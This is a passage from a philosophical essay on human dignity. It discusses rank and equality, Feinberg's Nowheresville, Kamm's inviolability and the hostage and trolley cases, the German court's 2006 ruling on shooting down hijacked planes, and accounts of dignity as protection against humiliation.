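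Waldron replies that the religious tradition had its own ranking, with human beings above the animals and below the angels, and that the philosopher John Locke argued that creatures of the same rank should be equal among themselves. Waldron also cites Robert Burns, whose poem "For A' That and A' That" keeps the language of rank but puts an honest man above a marquis or a duke. These examples show that people could get from rank to equality, but not that most did. Bossuet and Leo also believed that human beings ranked above animals, but they didn't see this as a reason to do away with social ranks.

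McJunkin points out that Waldron makes two separable claims: that dignity in today's law is a high legal status, and that this status developed from aristocratic privilege. Rosen's evidence weakens the historical claim much more than the claim about today's law.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the literary scholar Wai Chee Dimock and the legal scholar Don Herzog, who commented on Waldron's lectures, join Rosen in disputing that law is dignity's natural home. Dimock thinks dignity has many homes and takes a different shape in each. Rosen sees no need to give either law or morality priority, since philosophers can move back and forth between them. Waldron had said that "dignity" seldom comes up in ordinary moral conversation, but he later conceded to Rosen that he had overstated this. He still maintains that much of what makes the word useful came from law. That is believable,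 but it doesn't make dignity primarily a legal idea.

### Nowheresville

Waldron says that everyone now has the rank of someone who can demand a hearing. Perhaps this is the part of noble rank that matters, and we can do without the wealth that came with it. Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, tries to isolate this power by imagining Nowheresville, where people treat one another well but nobody has any rights.

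Feinberg begins by making the inhabitants of Nowheresville as kind as human beings can be. Then he gives them duties, but none that they owe to each other. Drivers there stop at red lights because the law requires it. If one of them runs a light and hits another car, he has disobeyed the law, but the other driver has no grievance against him. Feinberg also lets the inhabitants deserve things. A master may see that a servant has worked unusually well and that a reward would be fitting. The servant will be grateful if it comes, but it would not occur to him to complain if it didn't.

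People in Nowheresville can even make promises, as long as they owe it to God or a sovereign to keep them. A husband there who breaks his marriage vows wrongs God, not his wife. Feinberg compares him to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologise to his father, but he hates apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting his brother had a claim on him.

Nowheresville lacks the practice of claiming. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, any bystander can say that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone acting for him, can claim it. Jones is also free to release Smith from the debt. Unless he does, Smith must pay, because Jones has a claim to the money. Feinberg thinks that being able to make claims lets people look one another in the eye as equals. He suggests that human dignity "may simply be the recognizable capacity to assert claims".

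A Nowheresville prison might have treated Hope much better than Alabama did, since a kind guard would have brought him water. But if the guard had forgotten, Hope could only have wished for better luck the next day. In our world, he could say that the guard owed him the water, and he could sue.

*Claims and self-respect*, a set of Pomona College course notes, asks why the ability to criticise would not be enough for self-respect. The servant in Nowheresville could call his master mean and think well of himself for saying so. That seems right about self-respect, but anybody can criticise the master, including a visitor who has never met the servant. Criticism doesn't give the servant any special say over his own case, and he can't release the master from a duty that the master never owed him.

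A harder problem for Feinberg is that being able to assert a claim is different from having the authority to make it. He notes that a highwayman demands money without having a claim to it. A slave owner may know that his slaves can voice demands, and may forbid them to for that reason. If dignity is to protect the slaves, it has to be the standing to make claims, not just the ability to voice them. Feinberg describes what this standing does for people, but we still need a reason to think that everyone has it.

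### Does making a demand presuppose an equal?

Stephen Darwall looks for the reason in what people take for granted when they make demands of one another. He finds an early form of the idea in Pufendorf. Suppose Hope wants a guard to loosen the handcuffs. He might groan until the guard feels sorry for him, or he might tell the guard to stop because the guard has no right to do this. If the groan works, it does so by making the guard want Hope's pain to end, whereas the demand gives the guard a reason that depends on Hope's authority to make it.

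Darwall argues that a demand also assumes something about the person who receives it. Holding someone responsible is pointless unless she can understand the demand, accept it and hold herself to it. In holding herself to it, she makes the same demand of herself, so she too must have some authority to hold people to account. Darwall concludes that speaker and hearer share a basic standing, even when the speaker is insolent, and he identifies this standing with dignity. Following Kant, he also calls dignity a worth that has no price, but Waldron objects that this phrase adds nothing to Darwall's theory, which rests entirely on what people can demand.

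The political philosopher Rainer Forst makes a similar argument about justification. Anyone who imposes a rule on other people and claims to be justified makes a claim that they can question. He must answer everyone the rule affects, with reasons he would accept from them. Forst infers that every person has a basic right to justification. In his view, to have dignity is to be owed such reasons.

Sangiovanni rejects both arguments. Their most doubtful step is the inference from being answerable to being an equal. A plantation owner who orders a slave to fetch water and blames her when she refuses has to assume that she understood the order and could have held herself to it. But it isn't clear that he has to assume she may make demands of him. A sergeant can hold a private to account without supposing that the private may do the same to him.

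Darwall could reply that the owner blames her as well as pushing her around. If he only wanted to frighten her into obeying, a threat would be enough. By blaming her, he implies that she ought to accept the blame as deserved, which invites her to ask why. On this reply, she has the standing to ask, but the owner may think he has a good answer, such as that God made him her master. Forst would object that the owner would never accept this answer if their positions were reversed. The owner will say that their positions *can't* be reversed, because she is a lower sort of person. To rule that out, Forst has to assume the equality he set out to prove.

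Another difficulty is that some people neither make demands nor offer justifications. If a man's standing came from being addressed, a guard could chain him to a post without wronging him, as long as the guard said nothing to him. Darwall and Forst can reply that the man has his standing anyway and that addressing him only reveals it, but then something else must explain why he has it.

The arguments still work against many real oppressors, who were seldom silent. Slave societies published long defences of slavery. They also put slaves on trial, and someone who punishes a woman for a crime can't easily maintain that she is merely livestock.

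### Could a community take dignity back?

Maybe the man on the post has his standing simply because people count him as human. Suzy Killmister defends a view of this kind in a 2020 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She holds that a person has status dignity when they belong to a category whose members the community must treat with respect, and that human dignity is the status that comes with the category "human". She treats "human" as a social kind rather than a biological species, meaning that the category exists because people maintain it, like citizen or spouse.

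The political theorist Laura Valentini complains that nobody can say clearly what *inherent* dignity is, and that looking for it distracts people from the main job of human rights, which is to restrain the powerful. If dignity is instead a status that people confer, it is not mysterious. Waldron gives the example of ancient Athens as Hannah Arendt described it, where male citizens treated one another as political equals because this made a certain kind of shared life possible, not because they thought nature had made them equal.

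But a community that confers a status might also withdraw it. Rosen expresses this worry by asking who we are to decide. In 1907 the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall argued in a treatise that the well-being of what he called the lower races would have to give way to a higher life for a much smaller number of white men. If all his readers had agreed and changed their laws and customs to match, would the people he was writing about have lost their dignity?

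Killmister could first borrow Waldron's answer to Pinker, that people can violate a status without ending it. Slave owners who baptised their slaves and tried them for crimes were already counting them as human, so they owed their slaves whatever they owed any human being. In terms that Etinson takes from the philosopher Pablo Gilabert, such a slave keeps her status dignity and lacks only condition dignity, which is being treated as that status requires.

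This reply works only if the community's own rules include her. A society that had consistently placed her in a lower category from the start would be making no mistake by its own rules. Killmister might then appeal to a larger community, such as the people elsewhere who count her as human. But that makes the woman's dignity depend on the opinion of strangers, and there may have been times when nobody with any power held the right opinion.

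It would be better to tell the woman that her society *ought* to count her as human. She can suffer, she has plans of her own, and no decent person could think her life did not matter. These are excellent reasons to admit her. But she can demand admission as her due only if she already has a standing that no community gave her. Without it, she is like the servant in Nowheresville, who deserves a reward but cannot claim it.

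## Does dignity forbid sacrificing one person to save others?

If everyone has a standing that no community gave them, one person's claims can conflict with another's. Suppose a man is holding five hostages and will murder them all unless someone brings him the dead body of a woman he once saw on television. Only Ruth is in a position to kill the woman. If she does, there will be one murder instead of five. Walen (1995), in *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*, uses this case to set out a puzzle that the political philosopher Robert Nozick raised in 1974.

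Most people think Ruth may not kill the woman, presumably because murder is so terrible. But five murders are more terrible than one, so it is strange that the horror of murder should be a reason to let the five happen. Ruth can't answer that rights matter more than welfare, since the hostages have the same right not to be murdered as the woman. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.

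On that view, Ruth faces a constraint, a moral bar on doing something to a person even when it would do more good. The moral philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) explains that a constraint has priority over the greater good, rather than being just one consideration to weigh against it, so people may pursue the greater good only in ways that respect the constraint.

Nozick defended constraints by saying that individuals are ends and not merely means, and that each has a separate life. Walen, drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, argues that neither point solves the puzzle. If it is very bad to treat someone as a mere means, it is worse for the kidnapper to do it to five people than for Ruth to do it to one. Ruth can also know that all six have separate lives and still see no reason to favour one over the other five.

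Perhaps Ruth may not kill one person to save others because she would be the murderer. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel both tried answers like this, and Kamm describes how she came to reject them in *Frances Kamm*, an interview by Voorhoeve (2009). Suppose Ruth has planted a bomb that will kill five people. She now regrets it, but can stop the bomb only by killing somebody else. If the aim were to minimize the number of people Ruth murders, she ought to kill that person, but Kamm thinks she still may not. Someone could reply that Ruth should consider only what she does from now on. That gives the right answer, but it restates the constraint without explaining it.

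Walen's own solution is to ask what each person can claim from Ruth. The woman can claim that Ruth not kill her. The hostages can make that claim against the kidnapper, but they can claim only help from Ruth, and Walen holds that claims not to be harmed are much weightier than claims to aid. He compares two people who each invest $1,000. One gains $500 and the other loses $500 through bad luck, but the loser can't demand the winner's profit. Similarly, the hostages' terrible luck doesn't entitle them to the woman's life. This explains the kidnapping well, but it has trouble with the bomb, because there the five can also claim that Ruth not kill them.

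### What a permission would do to everyone

Kamm looks for the explanation in the victims' inviolability, their status as people who may not be harmed in certain ways for the sake of others. This status depends on what others may do to them, not on what others actually do. If the kidnapper shoots the hostages, they are still people whom it was wrong to shoot, just as Larry Hope still had his human dignity on the hitching post.

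Now suppose that Ruth *may* kill the woman. The woman has done nothing to make herself liable to attack, so the permission would apply to anyone in her position, including each of the hostages. Others could then permissibly kill any of the six to save a greater number. Even the five whom Ruth rescued would have a lower status than if she were required to let them die. *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability* (Richardson 2008) quotes a 1992 article in which Kamm writes, "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so."

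On this account, Ruth can refuse without treating the hostages' rights as less important than the woman's. Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, compares her situation to that of a student who may not cheat in an exam. The rule against cheating doesn't make it fine for him not to have studied, or mean that there is nothing wrong with failing. Likewise, the kidnapper may not kill the hostages just because Ruth may not use the only method that would stop him.

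The puzzle arose from the assumption that rights exist to minimize how often people violate them. Kamm thinks rights primarily express what sort of being a person is. Burri supports this with a passage from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who argued that because a person's body and mind are parts of him, he should have the main say over what others do to them. Quinn thought that if morality let others kill him whenever this was best for everyone, he would count as "a cell in the collective whole".

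Kamm still thinks the number of people saved matters. If Ruth could free either one hostage or five others without harming anybody, she should free the five. Voorhoeve suggested that rights might be like friendship, since a man who drops a demanding friend to make time for two new ones doesn't care much about friendship. Kamm rejects the comparison because she thinks we should maximise the number of people whose rights others respect, as long as we don't have to mistreat anyone to do it.

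Nagel later adopted Kamm's answer. In *The Value of Inviolability* (2008), he says that rights against being sacrificed or used have a claim to come first, for everyone, even when weighing the benefits would not support them. Gardner's review of Nagel's book *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays* quotes him as saying that the permissibility of harming a person is "an additional and independent evil", beyond the harm itself. Gardner doubts that this defeats the other side, because someone who wants Ruth to kill the woman could say that the killing would be unjust but justified, rather than permissible. The woman would then have a complaint, but she would hardly be inviolable, since anyone who could save five people by shooting her would be right to do so.

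Richardson has two other worries. The first is that if inviolability is good, people who judge acts by their results should be able to count it among those results. But nothing Ruth does can change what it is permissible to do to people, so she can't produce more or less inviolability. His second, deeper worry is that Kamm comes close to claiming that people have the status of being protected against the view that only results matter. Someone who holds that view will want to know why we should think people have this status.

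### Is it better to be inviolable or to be saved?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that a high status might also consist in how much others may or must do to save a person, which he called saveability. If Ruth may not kill the woman, all six people are more inviolable but less saveable, so it isn't obvious that their status is higher overall.

Kamm replies that a person's status depends on what is true of her as an individual, whereas the hostages have a case for being saved at the woman's expense only because there are five of them. She compares the hostages to knick-knacks. Their owner might give up a valuable jug to save enough of them, but this wouldn't show that any single knick-knack was precious. Kamm would test how saveable an individual is by asking how great a loss, short of death, we should impose on someone else to save one drowning person. Voorhoeve answers that we can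 still learn something about each knick-knack's value from how many it takes to justify giving up the jug. If the owner would give it up for two, each must be worth a good deal to her.

Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, gives Kagan's objection a form that Kamm's reply doesn't answer. She imagines a principle, called Save, on which nobody may kill people or let them die unless preventing it would require too great a sacrifice from the agent, or unless the only alternatives involve the death of at least as many others. Save protects each person individually. If it were permissible for Ruth to abandon the hostages to spare the woman, nobody would have this protection, including the woman. Kamm can't reject Save just because it mentions numbers, since she also thinks that someone who has to kill either one person or five must kill the one.

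Woollard concludes that Kamm has shown less than she seems to want. Kamm has removed the appearance of paradox by showing that someone can base constraints on the status of victims without having to minimise violations. But she hasn't shown that high status favours her constraint over Save, because it would be hard to justify killing the six people under her constraint and hard to justify abandoning them under Save.

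To choose between them, we need a reason to think that the woman's protection against Ruth matters more than the hostages' need for rescue. Quinn's passage suggests one, which is that the woman's life belongs to her, and the hostages' danger doesn't give them a share in it. This seems to me the best reason available, but it doesn't depend on comparing the two statuses.

The comparison may also support forbidding too much. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think he may turn it, but that it would be wrong to stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Voorhoeve asks why, if inviolability raises our status, we shouldn't make ourselves more inviolable by forbidding the bystander to turn the trolley. Kamm answers that we can't make ourselves more inviolable, because whether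 we have a status depends on what we are.

Kamm explains the two trolley cases with a principle that, roughly, allows people to bring about a greater good that harms someone, but not to bring about the good by means of the harm. In the side-track case, one person dies because the trolley is no longer heading for the five, whereas in the bridge case, the five live because the trolley hits the stranger. Kamm holds that the person on the side track is merely substituted for the five, while the stranger is subordinated to them. Woollard notes that Kamm admits it isn't clear whether this contrast can support all the details of her full principle.

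### Wishing for a status

Nagel once argued that everyone would be worse off without moral rights, even if people still treated one another exactly as they do now, and that moral rights therefore exist. He meant rights people already have, not laws they should pass. He admitted that this was a curious kind of argument. In *Wishful Thinking in Moral Theorizing* (2011), van Someren Greve recalls that Jeremy Bentham used the words "want is not supply – hunger is not bread" to mock a similar inference in the French Declaration of the Rights of Man.

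Enoch (2009), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice If p, Therefore, p (for a moral p)*, suggests that arguments from the goodness of p to the truth of p may be better in ethics than elsewhere. Let Gp mean that it is, or would be, good if p were true. Gp does not generally imply p, since it would be good if there were no cancer, yet cancer exists. But if p itself says that something is good, then p is equivalent to Gq for some q. Enoch thinks it plausible that the inference, which now runs from GGq to Gq, is valid.

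Van Someren Greve replies with an argument that applies to any bad event, such as a famine. It would be good if the famine were a good thing, since the world would then be better than it is. By Enoch's rule, the famine *is* a good thing. By the same reasoning, so is everything else that happens, and we live in the best of all possible worlds. Someone might object that a famine couldn't be good, so it makes no sense to suppose that it is. But if we can't suppose that facts about value are different, we can't use Enoch's rule to defend Nagel's argument either.

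This objection is stronger against Nagel than against Kamm, who believes that our status follows from our nature and not from the benefits of having it. But she can't yet say what about our nature makes us inviolable, though she suspects it has something to do with being rational. She told Voorhoeve that since she makes judgments about cases, she must have a conception of the person that explains them, but that she has not managed to articulate it.

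Burri thinks the common belief that nobody may push the stranger off the bridge gives us some reason to accept that people are inviolable, because their inviolability would explain the belief. Kamm is warier of relying on agreement. When a psychologist told her that people in different cultures respond to the trolley cases in the same way, she worried that she had only been reporting an ingrained response. She observes that people also share mistakes about probability, and that their agreement doesn't make the reasoning correct.

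### Does a sovereign person need rights over bystanders?

Michael Otsuka, another critic of Kamm, accepts that people should be sovereign over their own bodies and minds but argues that sovereignty involves more than inviolability. Burri imagines a man who keeps shoving and punching Bob. If morality forbade Bob and everyone else to fight back, onlookers could still say that hitting Bob was wrong, but they could hardly call him sovereign. A sovereign person must also have some right to enforce his rights.

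Otsuka suggests that this includes some rights over innocent bystanders. If Bob could save his life only by injuring a passer-by, permitting him to do so would make everyone less inviolable, but it would also make everyone's right to life easier to enforce. Otsuka thinks inviolability counts for slightly more when the harms are equal, so permitting people to kill one bystander to save one victim would leave them less sovereign. But he thinks permitting them to maim one person to save another's life would make them more sovereign overall, and he appears to think the same of killing one bystander to save several victims. If he is right, Ruth could appeal to the woman's own sovereignty to justify killing her.

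Burri replies by looking at sovereign states. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a country may wage war on an attacker but may not force a neutral country to take part. If a country could seize its neighbour's resources whenever it needed them, the neighbour would no longer control its own territory. By leaving others alone, an attacker can avoid giving them a right to fight back, but a neutral state has no such way to protect itself. Burri concludes that exclusive authority is the core of sovereignty, and that enforcement rights against innocent third parties take some of that authority away.

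Burri's reply works against Otsuka's claim about sovereignty, but she admits that people also want their rights to be effective. A person whom others constantly attack can't live as she chooses, even if the attacks are clearly wrong. Burri therefore thinks Ruth may step on a stranger's toes without his consent if this would save five people from a murderer. The stranger would lose very little control over his life, and the five would keep all of theirs. But if he may be used even in this small way, his sovereignty has limits, and we need to know what they are.

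### When the numbers grow

An absolute constraint holds however bad the consequences of respecting it, while a constraint with a threshold gives way when those consequences are bad enough. Many defenders of constraints accept thresholds. Walen, for instance, allows that someone might decently defend killing one innocent person to stop the destruction of a whole city.

Kamm can allow this because she thinks it matters morally not only that people can reason, but also that they are sentient and care whether they live or die. As Burri develops the idea, our rationality supports the constraint, while our sentience supports a concern for what happens to us. The constraint may outweigh that concern when there are five hostages but not when there are a million.

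A threshold does not bring back the original puzzle, because it does not require Ruth simply to minimise murders. That rule would justify killing the woman to save just two hostages. But any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If Ruth may kill the woman to save a thousand people, it is hard to believe that she would be a murderer if there were only 999. The best reply is probably that the line is blurred, like the one between a hill and a mountain, and that five is clearly below it.

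The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, as Kamm reports her, sets the limit instead by comparing what the right-holder would lose with what each of the others would lose, one at a time. On this test Ruth may step on the stranger's toes, because each hostage stands to lose far more than he does. But she may not kill the woman to save a city, because no single inhabitant stands to lose more than the woman would. Anyone who thinks that saving a city could justify killing her has to add together the losses of different people.

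A Kantian may object that a threshold gives the woman a price, namely one city. But a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, and the city's survival would not replace her. Burri follows Thomson in calling a permissible breach of a right an infringement and an impermissible one a violation. This lets us say that the woman still had her right when Ruth killed her. Her family could demand an explanation and an apology, even if Ruth had no better choice.

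### The hijacked plane

German judges had to decide whether the state may kill some innocent people to save many more. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians feared that someone might use a passenger plane as a weapon in Germany. In January 2003, an armed man flew a hijacked light aircraft over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre, but after about half an hour they realised that he was confused and acting alone. He landed once they had met his demands.

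Two years later, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if the circumstances suggested that someone meant to use it to kill people and if nothing else could stop it. The air force first had to try to warn and divert the plane, force it to land or fire warning shots. Six people who often flew complained that the law allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the section void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

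The German constitution allows statutes to limit the right to life, so the judges could not object to the law merely because it permitted killing. They held that no such statute may violate human dignity, the highest value in the constitution. The state must not turn a person into "a mere object of the state" or treat her in a way that calls into question her status as a subject. Lawyers call this the object formula. It doesn't specify exactly which treatment is ruled out, and the judges accepted that courts have to apply it case by case.

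The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers already treat them as objects. The judges reasoned that if the air force shot the plane down, the state would also treat them as objects, because it would kill them as a means to save others and decide on its own whether they were to live.

But on the usual definitions of using someone, the air force does not use the passengers as a means. Ruth's plan needs the woman's body, whereas the air force would prefer the plane to be empty. The judges' other point, that the state decides the fate of people who can't escape, describes the case better. But the bystander who turns the trolley also decides the fate of someone who can't escape, and most people think he may do it. If they are right, deciding such a person's fate isn't enough to make that person a mere object.

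The judges could reply that they were ruling on a law, not on a bystander's conduct. They decided only that parliament could not make it lawful in advance to shoot down a plane, and expressly left open how the criminal law should treat someone who did so anyway. The case resembles Kamm's argument because the six complainants objected to a permission that applied to them whenever they flew, though none claimed to have been on a hijacked plane. But parliament can create and abolish legal permissions, while Kamm thinks nobody can create or abolish moral ones.

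The judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. Attackers have dignity too, but the state treats them as subjects when it holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves by turning back. Burri says much the same about people who attack others. (The section was void even for these cases, because the federal parliament had no power to authorise the armed forces to use military weapons in this way.)

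The judges also rejected several arguments for letting the air force shoot down a plane with passengers aboard. They called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to being shot down. They said that anyone who calls the passengers part of the weapon denies that those passengers are human beings. And though the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, it may do so only by means the constitution allows.

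Another argument was that citizens must sometimes give their lives for the community. The judges answered that the law did not concern attacks aimed at destroying the state, and they did not decide whether such a duty could exist in that case. This leaves open the possibility of something like a threshold, beyond which the danger would be grave enough to permit the sacrifice. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the object formula, because a passenger would be just as helpless and innocent if the survival of the republic were at stake.

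The hardest objection is that the passengers will die anyway. Kamm specifies in her puzzle that the one person would otherwise be all right. This is true of the woman on television, but not of passengers whose plane is two minutes from a full stadium. If the air force doesn't shoot the plane down, the passengers live two minutes longer and thousands of other people die.

The judges replied that human life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left. That principle explains why a surgeon may not kill a dying patient for his organs. But the surgeon would be using his patient, whereas the air force doesn't use the passengers. An official who orders the shot may think that their lives are worth as much as anyone else's, but that nothing she can do will save them, and that she would have to make the same decision if her own family were on board. If she knew for certain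 that she couldn't save them, I doubt that she would be treating them as mere objects.

A minister deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked plane would almost never know whether its passengers were certain to die anyway. The German pilots' association told the Federal Constitutional Court that fighter pilots can find out little about what is happening inside another plane, and that people can generally only guess the hijackers' aims until the end. The cabin crew's union added that the situation on board can change within seconds, while messages reach the ground slowly and with mistakes. The fourth plane hijacked on 11 September crashed in Pennsylvania, possibly because its passengers fought back. A minister who ordered the air force to shoot down a plane like that might kill people who were about to save themselves.

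## Is violating someone's dignity the same as humiliating them?

An air force could shoot down a hijacked plane without insulting the passengers it killed. The minister could give the order in tears and put up a monument to them afterwards. Larry Hope's guards left him alive, but they taunted him and gave water to the dogs when he asked for some. Many people would more readily say that the guards violated someone's dignity than that the air force did, and some philosophers conclude that dignity protects people from humiliation in particular.

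Etinson argues for a view of this kind in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?* (2020). He starts with particular wrongs, asks which of them violate human dignity, and looks for what those have in common. He complains that philosophers tend instead to stipulate what dignity is and then work out what it requires. He uses "humiliation" and "degradation" interchangeably to mean lowering a person in social standing, whether or not the person feels it.

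### Three crimes, each told twice

Sheila cycles to work and locks her bicycle to a rack beside many others, and someone steals it. The thief has wronged her, but Etinson thinks most people would resist saying that he has violated her human dignity. Now suppose that Sheila is disabled and that the bicycle, custom-built for her at great cost, is her only way of getting around by herself. The thief knows this and steals it to take away her independence. This sounds much more like an attack on her dignity.

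In Etinson's second case, some teenagers throw a rock through the window of a shop closed for the night. In the altered version, the teenagers belong to the Ku Klux Klan, and the shop's owners are a Black family who have just moved into a mostly white neighbourhood. In the third case, two armed men try to take Charlie's backpack outside his building, and one of them shoots him dead in the struggle. Etinson then imagines that they kill him because he is an immigrant, or that they make him kneel and shoot him from behind, like executioners.

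Some philosophers, including Feinberg and Darwall, connect dignity with membership of the moral community. Etinson calls these Gateway theories, because they imply that any mistreatment of someone inside the gate violates that person's dignity. An ordinary theft from Sheila violates her property rights, so on these theories it should violate her dignity too. A defender might say that it does, but too slightly for most people to notice. Etinson answers that a small wrong can still be obvious. Everyone can see that the thief violated Sheila's rights, so if that were enough to violate her dignity, everyone should be able to see that too.

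Theories that base dignity on autonomy do better with Sheila, since the second thief takes away her independence as well as her bicycle. But they don't explain why it should matter that Charlie was kneeling, since he loses his whole future whether a frightened robber shoots him in the chest or a calm one shoots him in the back of the head as he kneels. Inviolability doesn't explain it either, because even the plain versions of the crimes violate rights to life or property that nobody may trade away for the greater good, so all of them should look like blatant violations of dignity.

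The versions do differ in how humiliating they are. The thief who targets Sheila exploits a disability that some people already look down on her for, and he forces her to depend on others. The Klan members tell a family that it doesn't belong. The men who kill Charlie also show contempt for him by making him kneel.

This is good evidence that people use the phrase "violation of dignity" mainly for degrading wrongs, but it is weaker evidence against Gateway theories. People usually make the most specific complaint that fits. A widow whose husband was stabbed to death doesn't tell the police that someone assaulted him, though stabbing is assault. Sheila may say only that someone stole her bicycle, because "he violated my dignity" would suggest that he had done something more. Etinson's argument requires it to be *false* that the ordinary thief violated her dignity, and that is hard to establish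 from what sounds natural to say.

### Three ways to degrade someone

The altered theft changes several things at once, including the thief's motive and how much Sheila loses. A real case cited by Etinson helps to separate them. Justin Levene, a paraplegic man, dragged himself through Luton Airport after baggage handlers lost his motorised wheelchair. He wanted to show that losing it was a matter of personal dignity, though there is no sign that the handlers had anything against him.

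Etinson can include this case because he thinks there are three ways to degrade a person. One is just to hold her in contempt, since he thinks that social standing, like friendship, consists partly in other people's attitudes. A white supremacist may treat his Black neighbour courteously while believing that the neighbour doesn't deserve it. On Etinson's view, this already degrades the neighbour, who could reasonably feel humiliated if he found out. That is hard to accept if standing means a person's general position in society, which one man's private thoughts may not change. It is easier to accept if people have standing in relation to each other, because this man doesn't regard the neighbour as an equal, whatever everyone else thinks.

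A second way is to express contempt. Philosophers call an act an expressive wrong when it is wrong partly because of the attitude it expresses. Etinson borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a man phones a sick relative. If he is worried about her, the call expresses care, but if he hates her and wants to enjoy how weak she sounds, it expresses something horrible, even if he says the same words. Telling someone to her face that she is inferior is worse, because the two of them can no longer pretend to be equals.

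What an act expresses also depends on public conventions. A man who tells a sexist joke to a female colleague shows disrespect for her even if he doesn't realize it. Charlie's killers degrade him by making him kneel even if they think highly of him. And a government can show disregard for disabled people just by forgetting to make public buildings accessible.

Insults may also have wider effects. *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (Simpson, 2013) examines arguments by Waldron and the legal scholar Steven Heyman for restricting hate speech because it violates people's dignity. Waldron and Heyman look beyond the hurt to its immediate targets and consider whether hate speech helps to sustain social structures that lower the standing of whole groups. That is partly a causal claim, so it needs evidence of how such speech affects a society. But the Klan members' rock would be an insult to the shopkeepers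 even if the whole town took their side.

The third way to degrade someone is to deprive her of the things that mark a person as respectable in her society, such as clothes, a home, a job or control of her own body. Levene was degraded in this way when he had to crawl in public, even if nobody despised him. A wealthy government may degrade some of its citizens by letting them live in squalor. Torture degrades its victims by leaving them exposed, helpless and often incontinent, and it also expresses contempt for them. Etinson thinks this combination explains why torture is the standard example of an attack on human dignity.

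He accepts that bad luck can degrade people too, and notes that many regard the memory loss of dementia as a terrible humiliation. But a disease can't violate someone's dignity. In den Hartogh's terms, the patient may lose some personal dignity, but her human dignity is at stake only in how other people respond to her, such as when carers mock her or leave her in dirty clothes.

Etinson also recognises that some humiliations have nothing to do with human dignity. A rival may refute a scholar's life's work, or a team may lose by a ridiculous score. The scholar loses standing as a scholar and the players lose standing as athletes, but they are all still equal members of society. For Etinson, treatment violates human dignity only when it attacks that more basic standing.

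### Does the victim have to feel humiliated?

Luban (2009), in *Human Dignity, Humiliation, and Torture*, argues that people can humiliate someone who never feels humiliated. In his example, a student drinks too much at a party and passes out. Some of the guests undress her, show her naked body to everyone there and dress her again, and nobody ever tells her. Luban finds the same view in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, where the rabbis condemn calling a man by an insulting nickname in public even if he is used to it.

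Statman (2000), in *Humiliation, Dignity and Self-Respect*, thinks accounts of humiliation based on human dignity are too "philosophical" and too far from psychological reality. On his view, a person suffers humiliation when her self-respect, which is a matter of how she sees herself, falls or comes under threat. This explains why humiliation can do so much damage, and it doesn't require proof that all human beings share a special worth. Statman could say that the student's self-respect was under threat because somebody might have told her what happened. But if everyone who was there died without telling anyone, the threat would be over, and they would still have humiliated her.

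A more serious problem concerns people who have been beaten down for so long that they no longer feel humiliated. Luban points out that if humiliation were purely subjective, mistreating these people would no longer injure their dignity. An oppressor could then stop humiliating people by crushing them completely.

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. Lukes (1997) explains in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* that Margalit asks whether the victims have a "sound reason" to consider their self-respect injured. Someone may feel humiliated without such a reason, or have one and not feel humiliated. Margalit thinks institutions give people such a reason by treating them as if they were not human, taking away their basic control over their lives, or rejecting them from the human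 family.

Lukes doubts that these amount to a single wrong. He notes that treating people like machines is sometimes proper, for example in an operating theatre. He also asks how anyone can tell which reasons are sound when people disagree. One of Margalit's examples of humiliation is a French school's ban on headscarves, but a religious symbol can mean different things to the pupil who wears it and the teacher who bans it. Margalit suggests presuming that vulnerable minorities are right about which gestures humiliate them. This is a sensible rule for officials, since it puts the burden of proof on the stronger side, but the presumption can be wrong, and the rule provides no standard for judging when it is.

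Etinson has a different objection. Sheila has done nothing shameful, and it would be better if she felt no shame. If she has a sound reason to feel humiliated, it seems that morally she should feel bad, on top of losing her bicycle. Etinson therefore prefers to say that she has *permission* to feel humiliated. The feeling would be fitting, but she makes no mistake if she doesn't have it.

This is a kinder view of Sheila, though it may not differ much from what Margalit meant. A man crossing a rickety bridge has a sound reason to be afraid, but nobody thinks he does anything wrong by staying calm. Talk of permission also doesn't answer Lukes, because we still have to know when a person has permission to feel humiliated. Etinson can point to his three ways of degrading someone, but then the treatment makes something a humiliation, and the permission follows from that.

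Patients who can't feel anything make the point clearer. In *Burke v General Medical Council*, reported in 2005, an English High Court judge considered the ban on degrading treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights. In a passage that Etinson quotes, the judge said that treatment can be degrading however unconscious or unaware the patient is. It is enough that "right-thinking bystanders" would view it as humiliating her and as showing a lack of respect for her human dignity. (The Court of Appeal later set aside the judge's declarations, so the passage is more useful as an argument than as a statement of the law.)

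The judge's view fits Luban's party better than Etinson's permission, since a permanently unconscious patient can't make use of permission to feel anything. Etinson could say that she would be entitled to feel humiliated if she woke up and found out. But the bystanders can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose a hospital leaves unconscious patients naked in a corridor, and everyone who works there has stopped noticing. The judge could say that these bystanders are not right-thinking, but then we need to know what they are missing. Presumably they are missing that the staff would cover these patients if they could object, which would be true even if nobody were there to see them.

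### Is an ordinary murder an affront to dignity?

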